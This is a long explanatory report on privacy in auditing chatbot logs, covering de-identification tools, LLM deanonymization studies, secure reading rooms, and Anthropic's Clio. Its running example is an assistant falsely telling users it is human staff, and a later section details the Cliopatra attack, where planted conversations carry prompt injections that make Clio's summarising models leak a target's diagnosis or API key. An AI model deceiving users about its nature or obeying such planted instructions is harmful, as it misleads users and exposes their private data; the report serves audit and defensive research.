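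California's Consumer Privacy Act covers larger for-profit businesses, so it applies to the developer but usually not to a nonprofit auditor. Unlike the GDPR, it doesn't require a legal basis for each use of data. It excludes aggregate information, and it excludes de-identified information if the company publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and binds recipients by contract. People have a right to opt out of the sale of their data, and "sale" includes exchanges for valuable things other than money. If a developer provided transcripts in return for a favourable certificate, someone might argue that this was a sale.

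A developer's own privacy promises can restrict an audit more than either statute, because American regulators can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. Anthropic, for example, promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees have no access to raw conversations in Clio's research runs, and says it may share aggregate findings with outsiders. In safety runs, results can be linked to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff can see them.

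These terms could allow Anthropic to give an outside auditor the count of 40 flags, but they don't similarly permit the auditor to read the 40 conversations and find out which flags are false alarms. Anthropic promises to keep those conversations from its own researchers, so it would have to change the terms and tell users before letting outsiders read them.

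## Letting auditors read transcripts with identifiers removed

About half of the running audit's 40 flags are probably false alarms, and the most direct way to find out which is to have someone read the conversations. The developer could first de-identify them by removing names, addresses and other details that point to a person. This protects users much less than most people would expect, because someone's account of their own life can identify them even without a name. The review is still worth doing if only a few people read a few conversations, in a place where they can't copy them.

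### What reading adds to a grader's labels

A good grader will often correctly label messages whose meaning depends on context, but the auditor needs to know how often, so somebody has to read real conversations and decide what the correct labels are. For example, when a user who has just had three wrong answers about bus times types "are you even human??", a grader may label that as a sincere question, while most people would recognise an insult. In another conversation, the assistant says it is "as human as they come, unfortunately", and only someone who scrolls back thirty messages learns that the user had asked it to play a tired comedian.

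Reading transcripts can also help explain a rate. Nearly all the denials might come from one app builder that tells its assistant to pose as staff, or from conversations in which the user has just said they are lonely. The grading instruction covered neither possibility, so the labels alone wouldn't reveal either pattern.

Human readers also make mistakes. In *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, three privacy experts judged whether each of 200 conversations disclosed personal information. All three agreed on 85% of the conversations, even though two of them had already resolved their disagreements with each other. At least two people should therefore label each conversation in the audit independently.

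### How software removes identifiers

The simplest method is pattern matching, which uses fixed rules to find text with a predictable format, such as an email address or a card number. Names have no such format, so developers also use named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the names of people, places and organisations so that other software can mask them. Microsoft's Presidio, a common free tool, combines both methods. A language model can also rewrite the text instead of only masking words, turning "a dentist in Truro" into "a health worker in a small town".

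Suppose the tenant had written this:

> I'm Marta Kovacs, 14 Quay Road, and my number is 07700 900123. I'm the only vet on the island who treats horses, I went back to work in March after having twins, and my ex-husband, who runs the lifeboat station, has stopped paying his half of the rent. Can the landlord keep my deposit?

Pattern matching would remove the phone number, and named-entity recognition would remove the name and the street. Anyone on the island would still recognize the writer and the ex-husband, who may never have used the assistant.

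Details that are fairly common on their own can identify someone in combination. Suppose a person has three details, shared by one person in 1,000, one in 500 and one in 200. If the details are independent, one person in 100 million has all three, so a country of 60 million would probably contain nobody else who matches. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans.

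Rewriting deals with such combinations better than masking, but it can remove evidence. If the software paraphrases the assistant's reply, "I'm a real person" might become "I'm really here", which no longer denies being an AI. Masking can also hide evidence, since it would turn both "I'm Claude" and "I'm Sam" into "I'm NAME". For this audit, the software should therefore mask the assistant's replies without rewriting them, and leave the assistant's own name unmasked.

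### What the filters miss

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small language model that marks personal details so that other software can mask them. It covers eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers, dates and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter caught 98% of the personal text in a standard synthetic test, but only 80% in a set of invented medical and legal questions. Unusual account numbers in the second set lowered the score, and training the filter on a small part of that set raised the score to 96%.

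A filter that misses only 2% of identifying details can still miss something in a much larger share of conversations, because one conversation can contain many details. If a conversation contains ten details and the filter has a 98% chance of catching each one, independently, it will miss at least one in about 18% of such conversations. With an 80% chance of catching each detail, it will miss at least one in about 89%. In a separate test with made-up sentences, street addresses were the hardest details to catch. The filter caught 41% of the address text when earlier words in the sentence indicated that an address was coming, and 21% without that clue.

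OpenAI's researchers say the filter reduces the amount of personal data in a text, but they warn against relying on it for anonymity. By design, it often keeps context that isn't strongly tied to a person, so it would probably leave in the vet's job and the lifeboat station.

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) independently compared several tools using a score that penalizes both missed details and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On medical questions, OpenAI's filter scored 0.46 and Presidio 0.27. GPT-4o, a much larger and now old model, scored 0.70 when simply asked to list the personal details. About two-thirds of what OpenAI's filter marked counted as false alarms, partly because the test treats only the questioner's details as personal, so masking the ex-husband's name would count as a mistake.

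The filter's performance in other languages is less certain. Uppala found scores of 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian, whereas OpenAI's own tests gave about 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian. The tests also used different data. Uppala used names in general text, where even English scored only 0.40, while OpenAI used synthetic examples of personal data. An auditor with Ukrainian transcripts shouldn't rely on either set of scores and would need to test the filter on Ukrainian chats.

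Mollaeefar and colleagues looked for personal details in 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had made public through share links. Their software first substituted coded placeholders for items that have a fixed format, such as phone numbers. A language model on the researchers' own machine then searched for other personal details. It found disclosures in 8.1% of the conversations, most often locations, followed by profile details such as names and jobs. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since people had judged these chats fit to share.

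The same study gives a rough idea of how much automatic detection misses. The experts labelled 200 conversations, and the software had found 69 of the 100 that contained a disclosure. It most often missed job titles and employers, the kind of detail that identifies the vet. It also wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. At that error rate across the whole collection, false alarms alone would exceed 8.1%, so the 200 can't be typical of the rest and the overall rate is fairly uncertain.

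### Putting names to redacted transcripts

A disclosure doesn't necessarily let a stranger identify the user. Three studies in 2026 tested this more directly. One used only interviews that Anthropic had published in December 2025, and the other two used them along with other data. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some details before publishing the transcripts.

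Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model with web search to try to identify the publications discussed in the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work. After checking the results manually, Li linked six interviews to specific publications. Some of the publications were theses, whose single author must be the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic responded to Li's report that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project from start to finish, which makes these transcripts much easier to identify than most chats.

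In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because their profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts and removed the direct identifiers. The agent then named 226 users correctly (67%), got 25 wrong and mostly gave no answer for the rest. These users had never hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to identify than most people. The agent also had a summary of each user's posts, while the running audit takes only one conversation per account. On Anthropic's interviews, the agent identified nine of 33 scientists, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

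Researchers have since tested what masking achieves. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew the right answer for each. They removed direct identifiers, and the best models still named the person in about 48% of cases. From the interviews that at least one model had solved, they chose 143 and tried several further defences:

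| What the researchers did to the text | Average share of people that the models named |
|---|---|
| No further change | 75% |
| Masked names, places and similar items | 62% |
| Masked them and paraphrased the text | 46% |
| Removed the passages most likely to identify the person | 35% |
| Replaced true details with plausible false ones | 34% |

In 85% of the 143 interviews, at least one of the 12 model set-ups still named the person after ordinary masking. Some models dismissed the false details in the last test as transcription errors. The rates for ordinary users should be much lower, because models could already identify the people in these 143 interviews before masking, and those people had discussed their lives and work publicly online.

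The same paper has the closest thing to a general rate. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks, though they couldn't confirm any of them. The rate for chat logs could be lower, because many users have little public information for a search to find, or higher, because they tell an assistant things they wouldn't tell an interviewer.

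None of these tests covers a reader who already knows the user, such as a colleague or an ex-husband, who can identify them without a web search. The risk of identification also grows after a transcript is published, because models improve and more information appears online. This is a strong reason for auditors to read transcripts where the developer keeps them and never receive copies.

### Project Lily

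Some developers already let people outside their staff read users' conversations. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. Leaked internal documents showed the contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as humanlike. In the second task, they judge something close to the running audit's question in real chats.

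OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Constantin identifies the tool as Privacy Filter, although the version in use may differ from the one OpenAI released and tested. The contractors don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's "memories", the facts ChatGPT has kept from earlier chats. The summary sometimes includes what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. It can undo much of the filter's protection by adding details from other conversations.

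404 Media, Cox's outlet, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users knew people might read them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, which it said covers users who turn on the relevant setting and happens after account identifiers are removed. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

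After Project Lily, a developer can't credibly say that privacy rules out any reading by outsiders. It can still object that contractors follow its instructions and work on its product, while an auditor might publish something embarrassing. But this objection concerns the developer's business rather than the user's privacy, because the user is equally exposed to either reader. An auditor also needs to read only a few hundred conversations, far fewer than contractors read.

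### What a secure reading room adds

Statistical offices and hospitals have long let outsiders use records that are too revealing to publish. Researchers who work with confidential US Census Bureau records swear a lifelong oath of secrecy and use terminals in a secure room. They can take results out only after staff have checked that the results don't identify anyone. The system at the South London and Maudsley NHS trust, which runs psychiatric hospitals, is closer to what an auditor needs because much of a psychiatric record is free text. Approved researchers search de-identified notes from inside the trust's own network, and a patient-led committee oversees the projects.

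Most of these rules could also apply to a reading room for auditors. The readers would pass background checks and sign agreements with real penalties. If they recognised someone, they would have to stop and pass the conversation to a colleague. Their computers would have no internet connection, printer or way to copy files. An access log would record every conversation the readers opened, and neither they nor the developer could edit it. Anthropic already keeps such a log for some of its business customers' conversations.

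Auditors also should not have general-purpose AI assistants in the room, even offline ones. In Wen and Li's tests, three models named 15% to 28% of the people without web search, apparently from what they had learned in training. Telling models to protect privacy helped only partly. In 37% of the cases where models given this instruction withheld the name, they had still retrieved it during their search.

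The room's staff would check every result for small groups before it leaves. They could release a count of 20 denials, but not a breakdown showing one denial at a property company in Lerwick. Readers wouldn't take quotations out of the room, because even a short one can be distinctive. They could invent an example to illustrate a type of denial in the published audit.

Mollaeefar and colleagues followed similar rules in their study. They kept the conversations on isolated machines, had people read only 200 of them, published only totals, and committed to deleting the data after publication. But no rule can stop readers from remembering what they read, so the best protection is to show them very little.

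If the developer runs the room where auditors read the transcripts, it can see which conversations interest them and might guess the findings early. An independent host would avoid this, but it would need a copy of the transcripts, which usually remain personal data even after redaction. For a few hundred conversations, a room at the developer's offices is probably better, provided someone independent keeps the access log.

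### Reading 340 conversations out of a million

In the running audit, the grader would first process the million conversations on the developer's servers, and the auditor would receive only the counts of sincere questions (2,000) and flags (40). People would then read the 40 flagged conversations and a check sample of 300, drawn at random from the 1,960 the grader didn't flag. The auditor would choose the random numbers so the developer couldn't pick easy cases.

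Software would remove the identifiers, including account codes and exact times. The room's staff would shuffle all 340 conversations together and hide the grader's labels, because readers who know that the grader flagged a conversation are more likely to see a denial in it. At ten minutes per conversation, two people would each need about 57 hours to read all 340.

The readers would start at the sincere question and open earlier messages only if they couldn't tell whether the user meant it. Hiding the earlier messages protects users only partly, because 60% of the disclosures in the long conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied came in the last quarter. The readers need the assistant's later replies, since a denial in any of them counts, but the software could hide the user's later messages until a reader asked for them.

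Suppose the readers confirm 20 of the 40 flags and find no denials in the check sample. The false alarms are then settled, and the only uncertainty within the 2,000 conversations is how many denials the grader missed. If it missed D of them, the chance that a random 300 out of 1,960 contains none is about (1 − 300/1,960) to the power of D. That chance drops to 5% when D is about 18. The 2,000 conversations therefore contain between 20 and about 38 denials, a rate of 1.0% to 1.9%. Reading more conversations would lower the upper limit:

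| Size of check sample, with no denials found | Missed denials still possible | Highest rate in the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 18 | 1.9% |
| 600 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.2% |

Reading 1,000 transcripts instead of 300 would expose another 700 people's conversations to lower the limit by 0.7 percentage points. That seems hard to justify unless the audit's verdict depends on a threshold in that range. The readers might also find a denial that the grader missed. If the grader missed two, as expected from its error rates, a sample of 300 has about a 28% chance of including at least one.

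The auditor could instead assume that the grader catches 90% of denials, as it did on examples with known answers. The 20 confirmed denials then imply about 22 in total, or 1.11% of the sample. For the developer's whole log, the 95% interval is roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. This is narrower than the 0.4% to 1.9% interval from labelling 5,000 conversations without a denial, because the auditor reads the 40 flagged conversations and removes the sample's false alarms directly instead of estimating how often they occur.

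Room staff might withhold a few transcripts, such as the vet's, because they are too identifying. If they withheld three of the 40 and the readers confirmed 18 of the other 37, the auditor should report between 18 and 21 confirmed denials. Leaving the three out without saying so would favour the developer if people were more likely to ask the question just after revealing something personal.

The 340 conversations are far fewer than the 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs that a US court ordered OpenAI to produce, but reading them still poses a privacy risk to users. At the rate that Mollaeefar and colleagues found, about 28 of the 340 would contain personal disclosures before filtering, and private chats probably contain more. If Wen and Li's 3.4% applied, a determined person with web access could name about 12 of the users, so the people reading the transcripts shouldn't have web access.

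Reading transcripts also lets the auditor check the denominator, which is the number of sincere questions. If a fifth of the 300 were insults or questions to fictional characters, that number would fall to roughly 1,600, and 20 denials would be a rate of 1.25%. Finding sincere questions that the grader overlooked is much harder. If the grader missed 1,000 of them among the other 998,000 conversations, readers would have to open about 1,000 private conversations to find one, on average.

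## Clio: grouping and summarising conversations without reading them

Even a careful reading room exposes 340 people's conversations to strangers. Clio, the tool that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, has Claude read the conversations instead and shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of conversations. It can cover a million conversations and detect habits that nobody thought to write a grading instruction for. A team of researchers chose to attack Clio partly because it is unusually well documented. They rebuilt it on their own machines and got their copy to disclose the diagnoses of fictional patients.

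### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Marta Kovacs, the island vet with the deposit problem, had typed her question into Claude's consumer app and then asked, "sorry, is this a real person?" Suppose the assistant had answered, "yes, I'm on the support team".

Clio first extracts facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code can compute some, such as the number of messages. For the others, a model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. In the version *Clio* describes, the small model Claude 3 Haiku answered questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" in at most two sentences. For Marta, the answer might be "to find out whether a landlord can keep a rental deposit". The later steps use these short answers instead of the conversations.

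Next, a different model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means, which places k points among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. In Clio, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to estimate how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

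A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original version, then writes a two-sentence description of each group, or cluster, and a name of up to ten words. It works from 50 randomly chosen answers inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside. The outside answers help it find what sets the cluster apart, so Marta's might be called "Explain tenants' rights over rental deposits" rather than "Answer legal questions".

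Analysts can't easily browse thousands of clusters, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories for them, and removes duplicate categories. It then assigns every cluster to the category that fits best and renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. In a hierarchy with L levels, each level has (top ÷ base)^(1/(L − 1)) times as many entries as the level below, where "top" and "base" are the numbers of entries in the highest and lowest levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 entries. Analysts see the result as a map or a tree, which they can colour by another facet, such as the share of conversations in which Claude refused.

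### Asking about the assistant's conduct

Nobody could tell from a cluster about rental deposits that the assistant had lied to Marta. To find out, the auditor has to change the question that the first model answers. The rest of the process can stay the same, as in this invented example:

| Stage | Facet about the user's topic | Facet about the assistant's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the user's overall request? | If the user sincerely asked whether they were talking to an AI, how did the assistant reply? |
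| Answer for Marta | To find out whether a landlord can keep a rental deposit | The assistant said it was a member of staff |
| Cluster | Explain tenants' rights over rental deposits | Claimed to be a human employee |
| Middle level | Advise on housing problems | Denied being an AI |
| Top level | Give legal and financial guidance | Answered questions about its own nature |

With the second question, Marta's conversation would appear near one in which a student asked about calculus and got the same false answer. An analyst looking at the map could see several kinds of denial that the auditor hadn't thought of, and evasions that the grading instruction doesn't count.

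A conduct question can easily produce misleading results, though, because the model will answer it for every conversation, including the 998 in 1,000 where nobody asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. Given a chat about book recommendations, Claude might conclude that the user prefers to sit still and so dislikes running. Similarly, if researchers ask what the assistant did wrong, Claude will find some fault in every conversation. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option or to filter the conversations first. Clio can already filter conversations using a yes-or-no question, and Anthropic used this feature in 2024 to pick out chats about US politics. The auditor could use it to find the 2,000 sincere questions before clustering.

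The cluster names can also make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic wrote the original instructions partly to catch abuse, and in them it asks Claude to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. As a result, ordinary legal help may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A cluster's name tends to reflect its worst conversations, so the cluster's size is a poor measure of how often the named behaviour happens.

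Cluster sizes are unreliable for other reasons too. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Claude may also split the same behaviour across clusters by describing it in different words, and two runs on the same data will produce different groupings. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends facets with fixed categories, whose answers Clio counts. The running audit's three labels ("no question", "no denial" and "denial") would be categories of this kind. The open-ended clusters could then help auditors see what the denials had in common.

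### The four privacy layers

*Clio* counts information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Four layers of protection are meant to keep this information out of the results.

The first is an instruction to the model that reads the conversation to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. This should remove "Marta Kovacs" and "Quay Road", but it might not remove "the only vet on the island who treats horses", which contains no proper noun.

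The second layer drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts. Even if Marta's short answer mentioned her job, it would be grouped with dozens or hundreds of other answers about deposits. The third layer instructs the model naming each cluster to leave out private details. Because the model describes what the answers have in common, it is unlikely to mention horses. In the fourth layer, another model reads the finished descriptions, scores them for privacy from 1 to 5, and removes any that contain private information.

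The second layer could hide the denials in the running audit. Anthropic doesn't publish its minimum cluster size. If it were 50, a cluster of all 40 flagged denials would disappear from the results, and the auditor might conclude that there were none. If Anthropic merged small clusters instead, as it sometimes does, the denials might appear with unrelated conversations under a vague heading.

With fixed categories, the auditor could still work out the missing number by subtraction, since 2,000 questions minus 1,960 honest or evasive answers leaves 40. Anthropic knows that suppressed counts can sometimes be recovered this way, but doesn't treat that as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

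A larger sample would also solve the problem. At 40 flags per million conversations, the auditor could expect 50 flags from a sample of 1.25 million, or 200 from 5 million. Anthropic put the cost of a run at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024, of which $45 was for having the small model read them. At that rate, 5 million conversations would have cost about $2,400. Running a million through Clio would cost less than paying two people to read 340.

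### What Anthropic tested

To test accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without being told the subjects, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. *Clio* attributes the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to handle such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between categories.

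People also checked individual steps on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most of the errors came from long conversations where Claude's summary left out some of the user's requests. Of 5,904 clustered conversations, about 3% didn't clearly belong in their assigned cluster.

These high accuracy figures are for facets about the subject of a conversation. Deciding whether a chat is about tenancy law is much easier than deciding whether a user was sincere. Anthropic says the original tests did not validate facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, and that nobody should cite the published figures in support of them. The auditor in the running example would need to test the conduct question separately, and would face the same difficulties as with any other grader.

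For the privacy test, a model scored the information at three stages in a sample of 5,000 real conversations:

| Stage | Share with private information |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | About 10% |
| After the first model summarised them | About 1.5% |
| Descriptions of clusters | None found |

The last result offers only limited reassurance, because 5,000 conversations produce far fewer clusters. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, which would mean the test covered about 50 clusters. By the rule of three, up to 6% of all clusters could then contain private information without any appearing in the sample.

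The test also depends on the model that did the scoring. It classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly, but Anthropic had made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless cluster descriptions. The test therefore shows mainly that the model detects details of that kind. It doesn't show whether the model detects that an age, a sex and a symptom could together identify someone.

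### Safety runs

Anthropic also uses a version of Clio to find people who break its rules. In these safety runs, staff can trace results to accounts, and Clio skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final check for private information.

The safety version can detect abuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No conversation broke the rules on its own, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. When Anthropic launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, staff also used *Clio* to look for harms that their earlier tests had missed.

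Clio can also help find errors in safety classifiers, a use that would suit an outside auditor better. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often its existing safety classifiers had flagged those conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but differed sharply in some clusters. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, probably because CVs contain personal details, and they also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

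An auditor could compare two graders in the same way to find likely false alarms without reading any conversations. If one grader flagged many denials in a cluster of comedy role-play and the other flagged none, the auditor would know to check that cluster. The method can't reveal mistakes that both graders make, and these are a particular danger when both graders are versions of Claude.

### What Clio can miss

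*Clio* describes several of the tool's limits. Because the tool looks for patterns across many conversations, it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that something never happened. A model may miss sarcasm or slang, k-means may scatter unusual conversations among unrelated clusters, and people who deliberately hide something may go undetected.

In the running audit, an analyst who sees no cluster of denials has therefore learned little. There might be no denials, or 40 that fell below the minimum cluster size, or 400 that Clio split among clusters about reassurance, customer service and jokes. Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads that need further checking.

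### The Cliopatra attack

Clio's designers considered the risk that private details might slip through all four layers by accident. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker tries to get them through deliberately. The attacker has no access to Anthropic's servers and only chats with the assistant, then later reads the cluster descriptions that Clio produces.

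Suppose the attacker knows Marta's age, sex and shortness of breath, and suspects she has asked the assistant about her illness. The attacker creates accounts and plants conversations that mention the same details, so that k-means is likely to group them with hers. The planted conversations also contain instructions aimed at Clio's models (prompt injection). Some instructions get the text past the first model more or less intact, and others tell the model that describes the cluster to include the medical history. The planted conversations contain no diagnosis, so if one appears in the description, it almost certainly came from Marta.

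The attack also exploits the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations. If Marta's joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description. Otherwise the cluster is too small and Clio leaves it out.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a copy of Clio that they built from its published instructions. They ran it on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, plus conversations about invented patients that a language model had written from a synthetic database covering 47 diseases. They attacked 100 patients one at a time, knowing each patient's age, sex and one symptom. A model that guessed the disease from those details alone was right 22% of the time.

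They tried the attack with four families of models running the rebuilt Clio:

| Models running Clio | Planted chats joined the patient's | Attack named the right disease | Attacker could answer without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |

The 39% for Claude includes lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed when the descriptions contained no clues. The last column shows the results of a stricter attack, in which the attacker answered only after a simple text search had found a disease in a matching description. With Claude, this attacker answered for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time, whereas guessing would have been right for about four of those 17. The stricter attack succeeds less often but is arguably more worrying, because the attacker knows when it has worked.

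Claude probably did better than Qwen partly because Anthropic had written Clio's instructions for Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available, so the researchers couldn't reproduce the original set-up exactly. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the clusters instead, and kept Claude 3 Haiku for reading the conversations.

### Why the privacy check missed the leaks

Annamalai and colleagues left Clio's final privacy check out of the main experiment and tested it separately, this time with an attacker who knew five symptoms. The check flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the other models' descriptions made no difference.

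The reasons in the checking model's output were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that ages and symptoms are common. Both are true, but a combination of such details can still identify someone.

There is some disagreement about whether this counts as a failure by Clio's own standards. The first model's instructions mention names, locations, phone numbers and proper nouns, but not diseases. Before any attack, Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in 49 of the 100 patients' summaries, which those instructions arguably allow. The scoring guide also gives full marks to a description of someone's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing in it identifies the person. The researchers reply that Clio is presented as protecting privacy in a much broader sense. Anthropic's 2026 list of privacy harms largely settles the question, because it includes inferring that a particular person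 has a serious medical condition.

The attack also worked on information that Clio's instructions more clearly forbid. In a smaller test, invented users asked for help with an app and included a company name and a secret API key. With Claude models, an attacker who already knew the company's name recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. The users had insisted that the key appear exactly as written, which made the leak more likely.

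A human reviewer might notice a cluster that describes one woman's symptoms in detail, so the researchers tried a disguised version of the attack. Its published description looks like an ordinary request for help with a medical paper but still names the disease. With Claude, about 15% of these descriptions mentioned the patient's age, sex or symptoms, compared with all of those in the plain version. The attacker could still give an answer for 25% of patients, down from 26%.

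### Would it work on the real log?

A thousand conversations is a very small sample for Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues increased the number, the attack became much harder, because the planted conversations had to find one patient among many more similar chats. These results are for Claude models and an attacker who knows five symptoms:

| Conversations analysed | Patients for whom the attacker could answer without guessing |
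|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

With five symptoms, guessing is right about half the time. If the attacker guessed whenever the descriptions didn't help, overall success would fall from roughly 63% to 51%, hardly better than guessing for everyone. The researchers instead emphasise the 2% of patients whose diagnosis the attacker could still extract with certainty. Both views are reasonable, because an attacker interested in one particular person would usually fail, but a company that promises to protect every user can't ignore that 2%.

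Sampling makes the attack harder still. Suppose a study uses one in every 1,000 conversations. The attacker would need to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there too. Planting extra copies also makes the target's answer less likely to be included in the description. If 1,000 copies reach the cluster, the model that describes it is still given only 50 answers, so there is about a 5% chance that the target's is among them.

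In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines noted that the experiment took place in lab conditions, and thought Clio might be safe enough in practice because Anthropic took samples, probably restricted access and didn't seem to share the data publicly. But Anthropic's privacy analysis presented Clio's design as protective in itself, without relying on any of this. Desfontaines compared this with cryptography, where experts don't take a new protocol seriously until its designers have said which attackers it should withstand and why.

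### Anthropic's response

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. They report that the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter restrictions on who could use Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough, since attackers can disguise a leak and no filter catches everything.

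In August 2026, Anthropic published Clio's cluster descriptions from the studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR. The release included a document of the kind Desfontaines had asked for, describing what attackers might want and know. Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone.

The Imperial team couldn't identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Although Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how Claude writes the descriptions.

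The Imperial test provides little evidence about Cliopatra, however, because the team received finished clusters and couldn't plant conversations before Clio ran. Anthropic considered such attacks and judged them possible but impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the study would be about. The planted conversations would also have to be sampled, form a large enough cluster and get past the reviewers.

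Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, and people who know them, can learn a study's design in advance. This objection seems fair, since the three groups began working with Anthropic in February 2026 and the conversations came from April and May. Anthropic also chose a period for METR that included the release of a new model, which would have helped an insider guess the dates. On the number of conversations needed, Annamalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already send conversations in bulk.

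Still, a real attack would be much harder than the one in the lab. Each of the three studies used about 250,000 conversations, more than the researchers tried. Nobody has shown that the attack works on a sample that large, though nobody outside Anthropic has had the chance to test it.

### When an outside auditor gets the results

Clio's safety depends partly on who sees the output. When only Anthropic's staff could read the descriptions, an attacker would have had to work there or know someone who did. An audit report that quotes the descriptions makes them available to everyone, including Marta's ex-husband, who knows her age and symptoms.

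Outside groups also find it harder to ask good questions. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company's teams refine the wording over many weeks of trial runs. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare Clio's answers with the conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

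Anthropic's reviewers also removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic shared most clusters about misuse and mainly held back those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Withholding these is sensible for security, but an auditor of the assistant's conduct would particularly want to know about them. Anthropic told the groups which clusters it had changed and why, so an auditor could at least report how much was missing.

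Higher minimum cluster sizes will protect users better but hide more of the rare misconduct. If the new minimum were 500, the auditor would need about 12.5 million conversations to expect 500 flagged denials. The safety version of Clio could show a cluster of 40. But its results can lead back to individual accounts, so Anthropic would have little reason to show them to an outsider.

The running audit can avoid the most serious part of the Cliopatra attack by using fixed labels instead of asking for descriptions. With three labels, Clio would return only three numbers: 998,000 conversations without the question, 1,960 with the question but no denial, and 40 with both. No model would write a summary, so planted instructions couldn't get a diagnosis into one. Annamalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's system for analysing ChatGPT conversations has this advantage, because it uses fixed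 labels and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users.

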